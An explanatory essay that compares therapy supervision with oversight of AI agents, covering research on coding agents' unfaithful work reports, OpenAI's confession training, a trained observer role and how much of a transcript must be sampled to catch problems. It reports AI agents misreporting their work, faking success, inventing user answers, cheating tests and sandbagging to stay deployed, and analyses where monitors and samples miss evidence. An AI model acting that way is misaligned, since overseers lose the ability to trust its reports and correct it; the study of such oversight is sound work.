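Weck, Maaß and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 73 supervisees to supervision based on either video or a verbal report, and found no significant difference in competence afterwards. Yet if therapists' accounts are often wrong, supervisors who watch recordings should be able to give better advice. *Video feedback in CBT supervision* (Gonsalvez, Brockman and Hill, 2016) describes an expert consensus that supervisors need to observe trainees' work directly to give accurate feedback.

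*Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision* (Kühne, Heinze and Weck, 2020) is the published plan for this trial. Psychology students each conducted 20-minute therapy sessions with a standardised patient, a person trained to portray someone with depression consistently. The students practised helping the patient become more active and working on distorted thoughts, which are two parts of CBT. They then had 30 minutes of supervision with a licensed therapist, in which they either showed the video of the session or described how it had gone. Two raters who did not know which kind of supervision each student had received scored the student's competence before supervision, afterwards and three months later.

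Kühne and colleagues expected video to work better than verbal report, partly because an earlier trial by Martino and colleagues had found that supervision based on recordings improved competence more. They planned for 68 students, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate advantage of 0.6 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed a smaller advantage. However, *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis by Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025), reports a negative effect size for the trial, which means that the estimate leaned towards verbal report.

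*Practice of therapeutic skills with memory versus video-based self-reflection* (Eisert, Kühne and colleagues, 2025) cites the trial as an example of beginners improving after only a few hours of training. The trial had no group of students who practised without supervision, so we cannot tell how much of that improvement came from supervision and how much from repeating the exercise. Both forms of supervision may have taught the students equally well, or neither may have taught them much.

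Other trials suggest that supervision does improve competence. Schreyer and colleagues combined three trials that compared supervision with no supervision and found a large average benefit of 0.95 standard deviations. In four trials that compared one form of supervision with another, including the one by Weck and colleagues, the average difference was only 0.12. This fits the idea that the form of supervision matters less than whether therapists receive it. But both estimates are very imprecise, the difference between them was not statistically significant, and Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Supervisees in their review also had about nine sessions of supervision on average, while the students in the video trial had one or two, so the benefits may not apply to such brief supervision.

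### Teaching and detection

The result is better evidence about teaching than about detecting problems. A supervisor can often teach well from an incomplete account. If a student says that her attempt to plan activities with the patient felt stilted, the supervisor can explain how to do it better, and the advice may be sound even if the student left out half of what went wrong. But to detect a warning sign that the student missed, the supervisor needs an account that includes it.

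Weck and colleagues measured how well students performed after supervision, not how many of the students' mistakes each supervisor had found out about. The supervisors also had less to discover than in ordinary practice. The patients were playing prepared roles, every student practised the same two techniques, and the supervisors had training and a manual, so the supervisors knew in advance roughly what the session should contain. A supervisor of real therapy may not know that a client has mentioned giving away his dog.

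Eisert and colleagues found some direct evidence that people can notice more of their own faults on video without becoming more skilled. They randomly assigned 34 psychology students to reflect on practice sessions either after watching a video or from memory. Independent raters found no significant difference in competence between the groups afterwards, but 26 percent of the video group's written comments on their own behaviour were negative, compared with 16 percent in the memory group. In a later discussion, only students in the video group said the exercise had made them more aware of their weaknesses.

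The groups were small, and nobody checked whether the extra criticisms were correct. Both groups had just 20 minutes for reflection, so the students who watched the video had less time to think and write. Another reason for caution about self-report is that students in both groups thought their skills had improved over the practice sessions, but the independent raters found no significant improvement in either group.

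Reviewing recordings can also take time away from discussion. In a trial of treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, Monson and colleagues found that consultation meetings which included listening to session recordings had almost no effect on patients' symptoms compared with no consultation. Schreyer and colleagues report the researchers' explanation that listening left less time to talk about the cases. A supervisor with half an hour may therefore teach less by watching a tape, even if she learns more about the session.

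Recordings can still improve teaching when someone else watches them. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes an earlier trial in which trainees treated real patients with depression and saw a supervisor after every fourth session. Some also received scores and brief suggestions from independent raters who had assessed their sessions. These trainees became more competent than those without the feedback, although their patients' depression did not improve more. The trial compared extra feedback with none, so the benefit may have come as much from the additional advice as from the recordings it was based on.

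A trial of detection would need to measure how often supervisors miss a warning sign, which the technique checklists and competence scores don't measure. Researchers could, for example, have a standardised patient show the same warning sign in every session, then count how many supervisors learned of it from the student's account and how many from the video. They could include sessions in which the student failed to react to the sign, which is when a verbal report is most likely to omit it.

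## What AI systems report about their own work

An AI agent, like a trainee therapist, usually gives the first account of its own session. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a login bug and then run all of the project's tests. The agent fixes the bug, runs only the login tests and ends with an ordinary summary, "Fixed, all tests pass." If the user asks whether it ran every test, it may say that it ran only the login tests. Developers can also train a model to write a separate report, which they score only for honesty. This report covers each instruction, so it should reveal the skipped tests even if the user doesn't ask.

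A model can report accurately on its own work in one of these settings and misleadingly in another. Researchers check this by comparing its reports with the transcript, as other researchers compared therapists' reports with recordings.

### How accurate closing summaries are

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of real coding sessions. They compared each claim with the transcript up to that point, and called it unfaithful if the transcript contradicted it or if it went further than the evidence allowed. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37 percent), and 100 of those reports had two or more. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, and the annotators could not settle some claims, so the rate among coding agents in general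 may differ.

Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69 percent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the user never received the change. A user who checked only the tests would have found nothing wrong. In another 13 percent, the agent misreported something it had observed, such as saying that a to-do list had grown to 14 items when it had 10. Users have more reason to challenge a false claim of success than a false claim of failure, which may inflate the 69 percent.

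*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, used an AI judge to look for overselling, defined as leaving a reasonable user with a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. The judge found it in 34.7 percent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, but in only 5.7 percent of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agents and for what. The SWE-chat figure is similar to the 37 percent but doesn't independently confirm it, because both come from the same collection. The judge also counted claims from any point in a session, even if the agent later corrected them, so these are not strictly error rates for closing summaries.

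The judge rated the overselling as severe, meaning flagrant or with serious consequences, in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions. In one such session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved the answers in a file of decisions for other agents to follow. The user discovered this only because they could not remember being asked anything.

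Omissions are harder to measure, and it remains uncertain how often a summary leaves out something the user needed to know. Researchers at Transluce found omissions difficult to detect because the judge had to search the whole transcript for something the agent should have done or mentioned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a closing message refers to about one action in eleven, but most of the other ten may be routine.

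Summaries may be least reliable when the work has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where a database shows whether each task was done. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success made up 75.8 percent of failures. The share of success claims that are false can be much lower. If an agent completed 90 tasks out of 100 and claimed success on those and on 8 of the 10 it failed, only 8 of its 98 claims would be false. But a user who relied on the summaries would learn of only 2 of the 10 failures.

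*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,118 episodes from real sessions in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 23 percent of them. Among the 1,504 episodes of all types with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem without prompting in 3 percent and after an objection in 91 percent. The study counted only problems that a developer raised, so it would mostly leave out errors that an agent corrected before anyone noticed.

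Tang and colleagues also found that objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving inaccurate self-reports grew. One possible explanation they offer is that training rewards working code and signs of completion, which are easier to measure than honest reporting. The increase in that share was not statistically significant when they analyzed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, so some of it may reflect a change in how people use agents.

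### Asking a follow-up question

An AI system sometimes answers a direct question about its work more honestly than it summarized that work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large, difficult tasks. The models often skipped the trickier parts and then reported that they had finished. When he asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically answered at once that they hadn't. So they either had this information when they wrote the summary or could easily recover it by looking back.

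Greenblatt's account is one researcher's experience with unusually hard tasks. The models often made excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, for example that the gap was a documented limitation and so didn't need fixing. But they responded much better to a human user.

A follow-up question can also produce a second false statement. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a conversation in which the model Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code, then repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The paper suggests that such answers are unreliable partly because developers usually train models to be accurate about the outside world, not about themselves.

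### How confessions work

OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more honest by rewarding them separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers the user and then writes a second output, called a confession, about that answer.

In one example, a user asks for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but some of the counts are wrong. Training rewards an answer for qualities such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety, and the false labels may trick the system that scores it.

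A system message, an instruction that doesn't come from the user, then asks for the confession. The model has to list every instruction and constraint that its answer should have met, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer met each one and notes anything that was ambiguous or a difficult judgement. For the chef's letter, the model reported that it had broken the rule about sentence length.

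A separate reward model, an AI system that scores outputs during training, judges the confession only for honesty, and its score does not affect the reward for the letter. The model therefore keeps any reward it earned with the false labels and gets more for admitting to them. Trainee therapists rarely have this protection, because the supervisor who hears about a mistake also assesses their work. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used confession training a quarter of the time and kept those examples separate from the ones that trained the model on its tasks.

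A model could still try to lie in its confession, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually earn more reward. In their example, a model facing a hard coding problem has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50 percent chance of passing them with a trick, so it is better off using the trick. If it then denies the trick, it might fool the second judge half the time. It could instead admit the trick and point to the code where it cheated, which a judge can easily verify. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

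This argument depends on the judge recognising true admissions more often than it accepts false denials. That is plausible for an obvious trick. But a subtle shortcut may be hard to explain and even harder for the judge to discover, and then a false report that everything went well could earn as much reward as an admission.

OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. During training, the model got better at fooling the judge with false labels in its answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted to nearly every broken word count. The result supports the argument, but only for a task where both the cheating and the admission are easy to check.

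### What the 4.4 percent figure means

OpenAI reported that, on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This false-negative rate is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions and had nothing to confess.

An overseer usually wants to know the miss rate, which here is the share of misbehaviour that the model left unconfessed. The two are related by a simple formula:

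false negatives as a share of all cases = share of cases with misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour left unconfessed

The same 4.4 percent can therefore go with very different miss rates. The table shows three invented tests of 1,000 cases each.

| How often the model misbehaves | Cases of misbehaviour | Confessed | Not confessed | Share of all cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 50 | 6 | 44 | 4.4% | 88% |
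| Sometimes | 171 | 127 | 44 | 4.4% | 26% |
| Usually | 880 | 836 | 44 | 4.4% | 5% |

The middle row uses the confession rate from OpenAI's paper. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior*, the average probability of a confession was 74.3 percent, and it was at least half in 11 of the 12 tests. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, another summary of the paper, says this average covers only cases in which the model misbehaved. The model therefore did not confess to about 26 percent of its misbehaviour on average, nearly six times the headline figure. The number of cases in the middle row is illustrative, because both published figures are averages over tests in which the model misbehaved at different rates.

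The two rates are easy to confuse. Quartz, for instance, reported that when the model breaks the rules, it fails to confess about 4.4 percent of the time. An overseer who believed this would expect to miss about one violation in 23, but in these tests the model failed to confess to about one in four on average.

### A separate observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trains a model to answer a much wider range of questions about itself. A chat model normally writes as the assistant, the role that talks to the user. The paper gives Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. At any point in a transcript, an overseer can ask the observer a question, such as whether the assistant really ran the code. The assistant never sees the exchange.

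The observer and the assistant are the same underlying model, so the observer can draw on the internal computations that produced the assistant's answer, which someone reading only the transcript can't see.

The researchers first trained the observer to predict how the assistant would respond to a message. They also trained it to explain odd responses that the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. In a second stage, the observer learned to reason about harder questions, including how editing the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour. The correct answers to the prediction questions came from the assistant's actual responses. Additional training kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

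They then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that were not in its training, including giving in to a user's opinion, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and claiming to have run code. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

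| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Similar training for the assistant, without a separate observer | 0.877 |
| General honesty training for the assistant | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model that translates the assistant's internal activity into words | 0.796 |
| A follow-up question to the original assistant | 0.776 |

Access to the assistant's internal computations seems to explain part of the observer's advantage. Two larger models trained on the same questions about Qwen scored only 0.684 and 0.647.

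AUROC measures how well a method ranks cases, so a score of 0.907 doesn't mean that the observer catches 91 percent of bad behaviour. The miss rate depends on how high the observer must rate a case before someone investigates. The researchers calculated these AUROC scores from the probabilities the observer assigned to two possible answers, without letting it reason first. When it reasoned and then stated a probability, its AUROC was 0.823, almost the same as the 0.822 for GLM-5.3, an outside model that read the transcript.

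Caution is also warranted because the researchers tested only one model, and the coding test had just 40 cases. They didn't check whether the observer's free-form answers were accurate, and an overseer would need such answers for an account of a long session.

Training the observer also improved the assistant's answers to ordinary follow-up questions, from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers don't know why. The assistant may have learned to report on itself, or its behaviour may have become easier to detect. If the gain holds in other models, a developer could get much of the benefit of an observer by training one and then asking the assistant instead.

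### Errors that a system does not recognise

Honesty training can't make a system report an error that it doesn't recognise. OpenAI found that almost all of its model's failures to confess came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. Similarly, the trainee who never took in her client's remark about the dog could truthfully say that she had withheld nothing.

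An agent can also have good evidence of success and still be wrong. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build other agents to a customer's written requirements. When building from scratch, they could test their work on two sample cases, and the researchers then ran it on six new ones. Work that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the sample cases averaged only 9.9 on the new ones. A coding agent could therefore have honestly reported its high score and still badly misled the customer about how well the work would perform on new cases.

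But agents miss some errors only because they haven't looked. In a case that Yang and colleagues describe, a user's database was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and assured the user that they would now exist, but the same errors came back. When the user complained, the agent reread the code and found that the code was discarding every command because each one began with a comment.

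A request for a detailed report can prompt the same kind of check. To report that the word counts in the chef's letter were wrong, the model had to compare its sentences with the rule it was given. An AI system has an advantage over a therapist because it can reread what it did, until compaction removes part of the record. Rereading won't help if the system misunderstands the instruction or lacks the skill to spot the error.

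A confession follows a fixed structure, and Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem they hadn't thought to ask about. They expect the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to be better at revealing such unexpected problems.

The observer may detect some influences that the assistant would not report. In one of the five tests, irrelevant information about people's values shifted the assistant's numerical estimates, and the observer predicted the direction of the shift better than the other methods did. It may have learned the assistant's habits rather than read its internal states. The prediction is useful to the overseer either way, but someone must first suspect a bias and ask about it.

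### Whether honest reporting carries over to new settings

Developers can reply that most overseers are far from this limit. Many false summaries concern things the model could have reported correctly, and training can make it do so. This training is much more useful if it also works on tasks and kinds of misbehaviour it did not cover.

The evidence so far is encouraging. OpenAI tested confessions on tasks unlike those in training. The observer learned from everyday questions but could detect lies and cheating. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) offers early evidence that a model trained to admit simple mistakes may also become more honest about other wrongdoing, such as pursuing a hidden objective.

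It is less certain that confession training makes models more honest rather than more thorough. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, its reports were mostly accurate even before training. Clearer reports help an overseer whether they reflect honesty or thoroughness, but this comparison can't show that the training would overcome a strong incentive to lie.

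By contrast, in one test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, the model seemed less likely to confess fully after training. It had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent failures to confess fully, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the limit. An overseer who read such a confession could mistake deliberate wrong answers for a lack of ability.

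Hidden objectives may be harder still. Li and colleagues put the objectives in the model's instructions, where it could read them, but they caution that a model might acquire an objective during training and pursue it without being able to describe it. The observer's tests did not include models with hidden objectives from further training.

OpenAI designed the confession to cover only the model's last answer, which limits its use in long sessions. In a coding session with 13 prompts, about the average in SWE-chat, a confession requested at the end would not cover a shortcut taken in the third answer. The overseer could request a confession after every answer, but would then have 13 reports to read and might still miss a problem that developed gradually over several answers.

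Developers could also undermine honest reporting by penalising a model for what it confesses. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this rewards the model for hiding the same behaviour next time. The researchers who built the observer similarly advise against using its reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. Developers can still use a confession to repair a test that the model cheated on.

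## What a sample of the recording can show

If a trainee therapist doesn't notice a client's remark, she can't report it to her supervisor, but a recording of the session will contain it. The supervisor will still miss it unless he plays that part. If he has half an hour for a 50-minute recording, he has to choose which parts to watch. A developer with one afternoon to review several hundred transcripts of AI sessions also has to choose what to read.

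How much of a recording an overseer needs to watch depends on what they want to learn. Ten minutes can give a fair picture of usual quality, such as how warmly a therapist speaks or how carefully a coding agent tests its changes, because such behaviour recurs throughout a session and almost any few minutes will contain some of it. A sample of that length can still miss a rare event, such as a single remark about a dog or the one command that deleted the wrong folder.

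### Who or what chooses the sample

In a random sample, every session or minute has a known chance of selection. *Feasibility pilot of a novel coaching intervention to optimize cannabis use* describes coaching for veterans with chronic pain. The researchers randomly selected 20 percent of the recorded sessions and rated a random 20-minute segment of each. If the sessions lasted an hour, the raters heard only about one minute in fifteen, but the coaches could not choose which minutes were rated.

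A fixed sample covers the same parts of the work every time. Couturier, Kimber and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment*, asked therapists who were treating eating disorders for recordings of the first three sessions and of four more from set phases of the treatment. A therapist on this schedule can't leave out a first session that went badly. But the sample also leaves out the same parts every time, so a worker who knows the schedule can tell which parts nobody will check.

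Supervisors also ask trainees to pick an excerpt themselves. *An Empirical Method for Spot-Checking Supervision Videotapes* cites a 2008 article by Huhra and colleagues, who warn that counsellors are likely to choose a segment that fits their own view of the client or the session. A trainee who thinks her client's trouble is his marriage will probably bring the ten minutes about his marriage. Letting her choose can be good for teaching, since she may well bring the passage where she felt stuck, but she has no reason to select a remark she never noticed. Similarly, if an agent runs only the login tests and quotes their output in its closing summary, the excerpt is genuine but doesn't show that the other tests weren't run. Nicole Stargell, who wrote the spot-checking study, suggests that supervisors compare the trainee's clip with other parts of the same tape.

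### A test of four fixed windows

Stargell (2015) tested whether the four five-minute windows she recommends can represent a whole counselling video. She spread the windows out because Riley-Tillman and colleagues had found, in earlier research on children's behaviour, that four separate five-minute segments gave more accurate ratings than one 20-minute segment.

Stargell used 15 videos from a university training clinic, which showed five pairs of trainee counsellors and student clients at their first, middle and last sessions. Two people rated the videos on a 26-item scale of nonverbal immediacy, meaning signals of warmth and closeness such as eye contact and gestures. One person watched the whole video and the other watched only the four segments, and they swapped roles after each video. Each viewing produced a score for the counsellor and another for the client, which gave 30 pairs of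 scores to compare. The average score was 85.5 for whole videos and 84.5 for segments, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.635).

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equivalent. To show equivalence, a researcher decides in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then checks that the data rule out anything larger. Stargell's figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 points higher for the segments to about 5 points lower. Some supervisors would care about a difference of five points, which is half the typical spread between scores. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 30 scores come from only five pairs of people.

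As with the role-plays in Philadelphia, scores that match on average may not match for a particular session. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a review of research on short excerpts, ask whether the people who score high on the excerpt also score high on the full recording. Stargell did not report the correlation between the two scores, but her averages, spreads and test result imply that it was between 0.2 and 0.5, which is low. Some of the disagreement may come from the raters, since a different person always watched the longer version. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who used the segments to judge a single session could misjudge it badly.

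The study also covers only nonverbal behaviour, which Stargell says may be more consistent than other counselling skills. Her windows leave out minutes 5–15, 20–30 and 35–40, and everything after minute 45. The client in the earlier example mentioned his dog near the end of a 50-minute session. If he did so at minute 47, a supervisor who followed the schedule would miss it, along with anything difficult that other clients saved for the last few minutes. A random selection of 20 minutes would have a 40 percent chance of including minute 47.

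### How many minutes represent one session

Better evidence for short samples comes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people talk themselves into a change. Murphy and Hall describe a 2018 study by Caperton and colleagues of sessions averaging 28 minutes, in which coders had already classified what the therapist said. About 8 minutes were enough to represent the whole session reliably. Couturier and colleagues report the same result as a third of a session, or about nine minutes. Carcone and colleagues found that six two-minute excerpts from across the session were enough for counselling sessions of 20 to 30 minutes.

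These researchers measured things that counsellors do often, such as asking open questions. The results are less consistent for other behaviour. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Thin Slice Sampling for Parent–Infant Interactions* (Burgess, Costantini and colleagues, 2023) compared excerpts of one to four minutes with full five-minute recordings and found that how well they matched differed greatly between behaviours. James and colleagues, whom Murphy and Hall also cite, found that three minutes of play between mothers and their deaf children did not represent the full 18 minutes. How much a behaviour varies also matters, as well as how often it occurs. In *On the Representativeness of Behavior Observation Samples in Classrooms*, researchers recorded the problem behaviour of three pupils over four school days, and most brief observations matched the daily average when the behaviour varied little.

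Where the excerpt comes from can also make a difference. Murphy and Hall advise against taking it from the very beginning, and in their earlier research, excerpts from the middle generally represented the whole better than those from either end. In *Assessment of adherence and competence in cognitive therapy* (Weck, Bohn and colleagues, 2011), four raters judged 34 therapy sessions from the middle section or from the entire recording. The middle section was about as good as the entire recording for an overall rating. Agreement between raters was 0.81 for how closely therapists followed the treatment and 0.71 for how skilfully they did so. But for specific aspects of the therapist's work, raters were more reliable with the entire session.

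The standard fidelity measure for motivational interviewing, CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, involves this trade-off. A rater listens once to a 20-minute segment. CASAA, a research centre at the University of New Mexico, acknowledges that this method is too short to measure some important things, including what clients say in favour of changing.

### How many sessions represent a therapist

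A reliable rating of one session may be a poor guide to the therapist's other sessions. Southam-Gerow, Bonifay and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizability and Decision Studies of a Treatment Adherence Instrument*, examined how many sessions need to be rated. Two doctoral students independently coded 543 recordings of 13 therapists, who had treated 52 young people for anxiety in two trials of cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers separated the sources of variation in the scores and calculated that averaging out the unwanted variation would take at least ten sessions per patient, assuming 12 patients per therapist and two coders.

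That comes to 120 recordings for each therapist. At 50 minutes a recording, each coder would need 100 hours per therapist. Southam-Gerow and colleagues call this challenging even for well-funded research, and no ordinary supervisor could do it. A supervisor needs less precision than a trial does, but the result suggests that one or two tapes are too few to judge a therapist.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Murphy and Hall recommend for planning such studies, shows why more sessions help. If two single sessions by the same therapist correlate at r, the reliability of an average over m sessions is:

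reliability = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose that r is 0.3. Two sessions then give a reliability of 0.46, and ten give 0.81. In 100 minutes, a supervisor could watch two whole sessions or nine minutes of each of eleven sessions. If nine minutes represent a session almost as well as the full recording, the eleven short samples have a reliability of nearly 0.83. Watching a little of many sessions is therefore a better way to judge usual quality than watching all of a few.

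### The chance of catching a rare event

The same plan can work badly for rare events. If an overseer reads 20 randomly chosen turns from a 200-turn AI session, the fraction reviewed, f, is 0.1. For now, this example assumes that she recognises any problem she reads.

If the agent deletes the wrong folder in turn 137 and no other turn shows it, the reader catches the deletion with probability f, or 10 percent. Her skill and the seriousness of the deletion don't affect this probability, because catching it depends only on whether turn 137 is in the sample.

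Repeated problems are easier to find. Suppose the agent switches off a failing test on five separate occasions. The sample misses any one of them with probability 0.9 and all five with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, which is 0.59. She therefore catches at least one with probability 0.41. For k independent events the formula is:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Evidence that lies in two places is much harder to find. For example, a user tells the agent in turn 12 that a database is live and must not change, and the agent changes it in turn 160. The command looks routine to anyone who hasn't read turn 12, so the overseer needs both turns in her sample. The probability of that is close to f², or 1 percent. In the case Sun and colleagues describe, an agent drops incomplete records from a dataset and the evidence lies in three places, so the probability falls to about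 one in a thousand.

| What the overseer has to read | Formula | Chance when f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One particular turn | f | 10% |
| At least one of 5 turns | 1 − (1 − f)^5 | 41% |
| At least one of 22 turns | 1 − (1 − f)^22 | 90% |
| Both of two distant turns | f² | 1% |
| All of three distant turns | f³ | 0.1% |

When evidence is scattered across a session, reading more of the recording only slowly improves the chance of seeing all of it. If the evidence is split between two distant turns, the overseer would have to read about 71 percent of the session, or 141 of the 200 turns, to have an even chance of seeing both.

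These figures apply if she picks 20 separate turns. A single turn is often hard to understand without its neighbours, so she might prefer one block of 20 in a row. If the two relevant turns are next to each other, a block raises her chance of seeing both from 1 percent to close to 10. But one block can never include both turn 12 and turn 160. A block is also worse for finding repeated problems that cluster together. If all five switched-off tests fall within a few turns of each other, the block will probably include all of them or none, so her chance of finding any drops from 41 percent to little more than 10.

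*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest, from which an overseer may learn more than from the entire transcript. That works once she has found the moment, but if she read that much around each of her 20 random turns, she could end up reading most of the session. The guide also suggests reading just the start and end of some transcripts to get through more of them. In the database example, she might then see the user's instruction in turn 12 but miss the command in turn 160.

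### When the sample turns up nothing

An overseer who reads a sample and finds no problem still can't conclude that there is none. Suppose she reads a random tenth of 1,000 sessions, each in full. If a share p of all sessions has the problem, the chance that n random sessions include no case is (1 − p)^n. She can rule out any value of p that would make an empty sample very unlikely, by convention less than 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit:

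upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n randomly sampled sessions shows a problem, the 95 percent upper bound on the problem's rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a sample of 100 sessions from 1,000, the bound is 3 percent, so about 30 of the 1,000 could still have the problem. The formula for repeated events gives nearly the same answer, since a random tenth of the sessions would include at least one of 29 bad ones with probability 0.95.

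Statisticians call 3/n the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists use it to estimate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

A smaller sample can show no damage even when the damage rate is high. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on office tasks and recorded whether they did any damage. On many tasks the agents did none in eight runs, but the 95 percent interval for the damage rate still reached 36.9 percent. With sixteen clean runs, it still reached 20.6 percent. On one task, the agent did damage in four of 32 runs. At that rate, about a third of all sets of eight runs would show no damage.

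If the overseer of a 200-turn session reads 20 random turns and finds nothing wrong, a problem could still be present in about one turn in seven.

All of this assumes that the reader recognises every problem she sees, which is unrealistic. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who meets a claim of zero events to ask how thorough the search was. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) builds this into its planning. It assumes that a person recognises 80 percent of violations and an automated scanner 50 percent, and that neither raises false alarms. To conclude that fewer than 5 percent of transcripts contain a violation, a person would need to read about 75 without finding one, and a scanner about 120. Both numbers fit a simple extension of the rule of three, in which s is the probability of recognising a problem in a session that has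 one:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

The extension also covers an overseer who reads only part of each session, since skipping the relevant turn has the same effect as failing to recognise the problem in it. If she can read 20,000 turns, she could read 100 complete sessions or a random tenth of the turns in each of 1,000 sessions. The table shows the upper bound on the share of sessions with a problem if she finds none, again assuming that she recognises any problem she reads.

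| Evidence in each affected session | 100 sessions read in full | A tenth of each of 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| In one turn | 3% | 3% |
| In any of five turns | 3% | 0.7% |
| In two distant turns, both needed | 3% | 30% |

Reading a little of many sessions works better for judging usual quality and for finding problems that recur within a session. But an overseer worried about decisions whose evidence is scattered through a session should read fewer sessions from beginning to end.

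Neither plan will reveal problems that occur once in a million sessions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe answers in a small test and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Their method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, however small the probability. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can forecast the model's behaviour on up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested, which they could not do from a count of zero bad answers.

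### Sampling by risk

An overseer who has some idea where the trouble is can do far better than random sampling. Behaviour analysts face a similar difficulty with clients whose problem behaviour is rare. According to *Functional Analysis Decision-Making Considerations*, they either observe for longer, sometimes for a whole day, or wait for the behaviour to occur before starting a session.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar approach to AI training, where a model can earn a high score by cheating. Every one to three days, the developers ran automatic checks on 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. They searched for signs of cheating, such as an agent reading the files used to grade it, and for large groups of sessions with identical scores, which usually meant that the same answer would earn that score every time. Then they took the three highest-scoring sessions in each of 147 training environments,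 reconstructed what the agent had made and examined what it did. These 441 sessions were at most about 4 percent of the total, but a session in which the agent cheated successfully is likely to be among the highest-scoring.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* lists other useful signs. An agent that succeeds in suspiciously few steps may have found a shortcut, and one that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones is also worth checking.

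Risk-based sampling can find more problems than random sampling, but it doesn't show how common they are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions have a serious problem, and a monitor flags 100 sessions, including 15 of those 20. An overseer who reads the flagged sessions finds 15 problems, while one who reads 100 random sessions finds two on average and has a 12 percent chance of finding none. But the first overseer's sample has a problem rate of 15 percent, compared with 2 percent across all sessions, and she can't tell from it that the monitor missed five cases.

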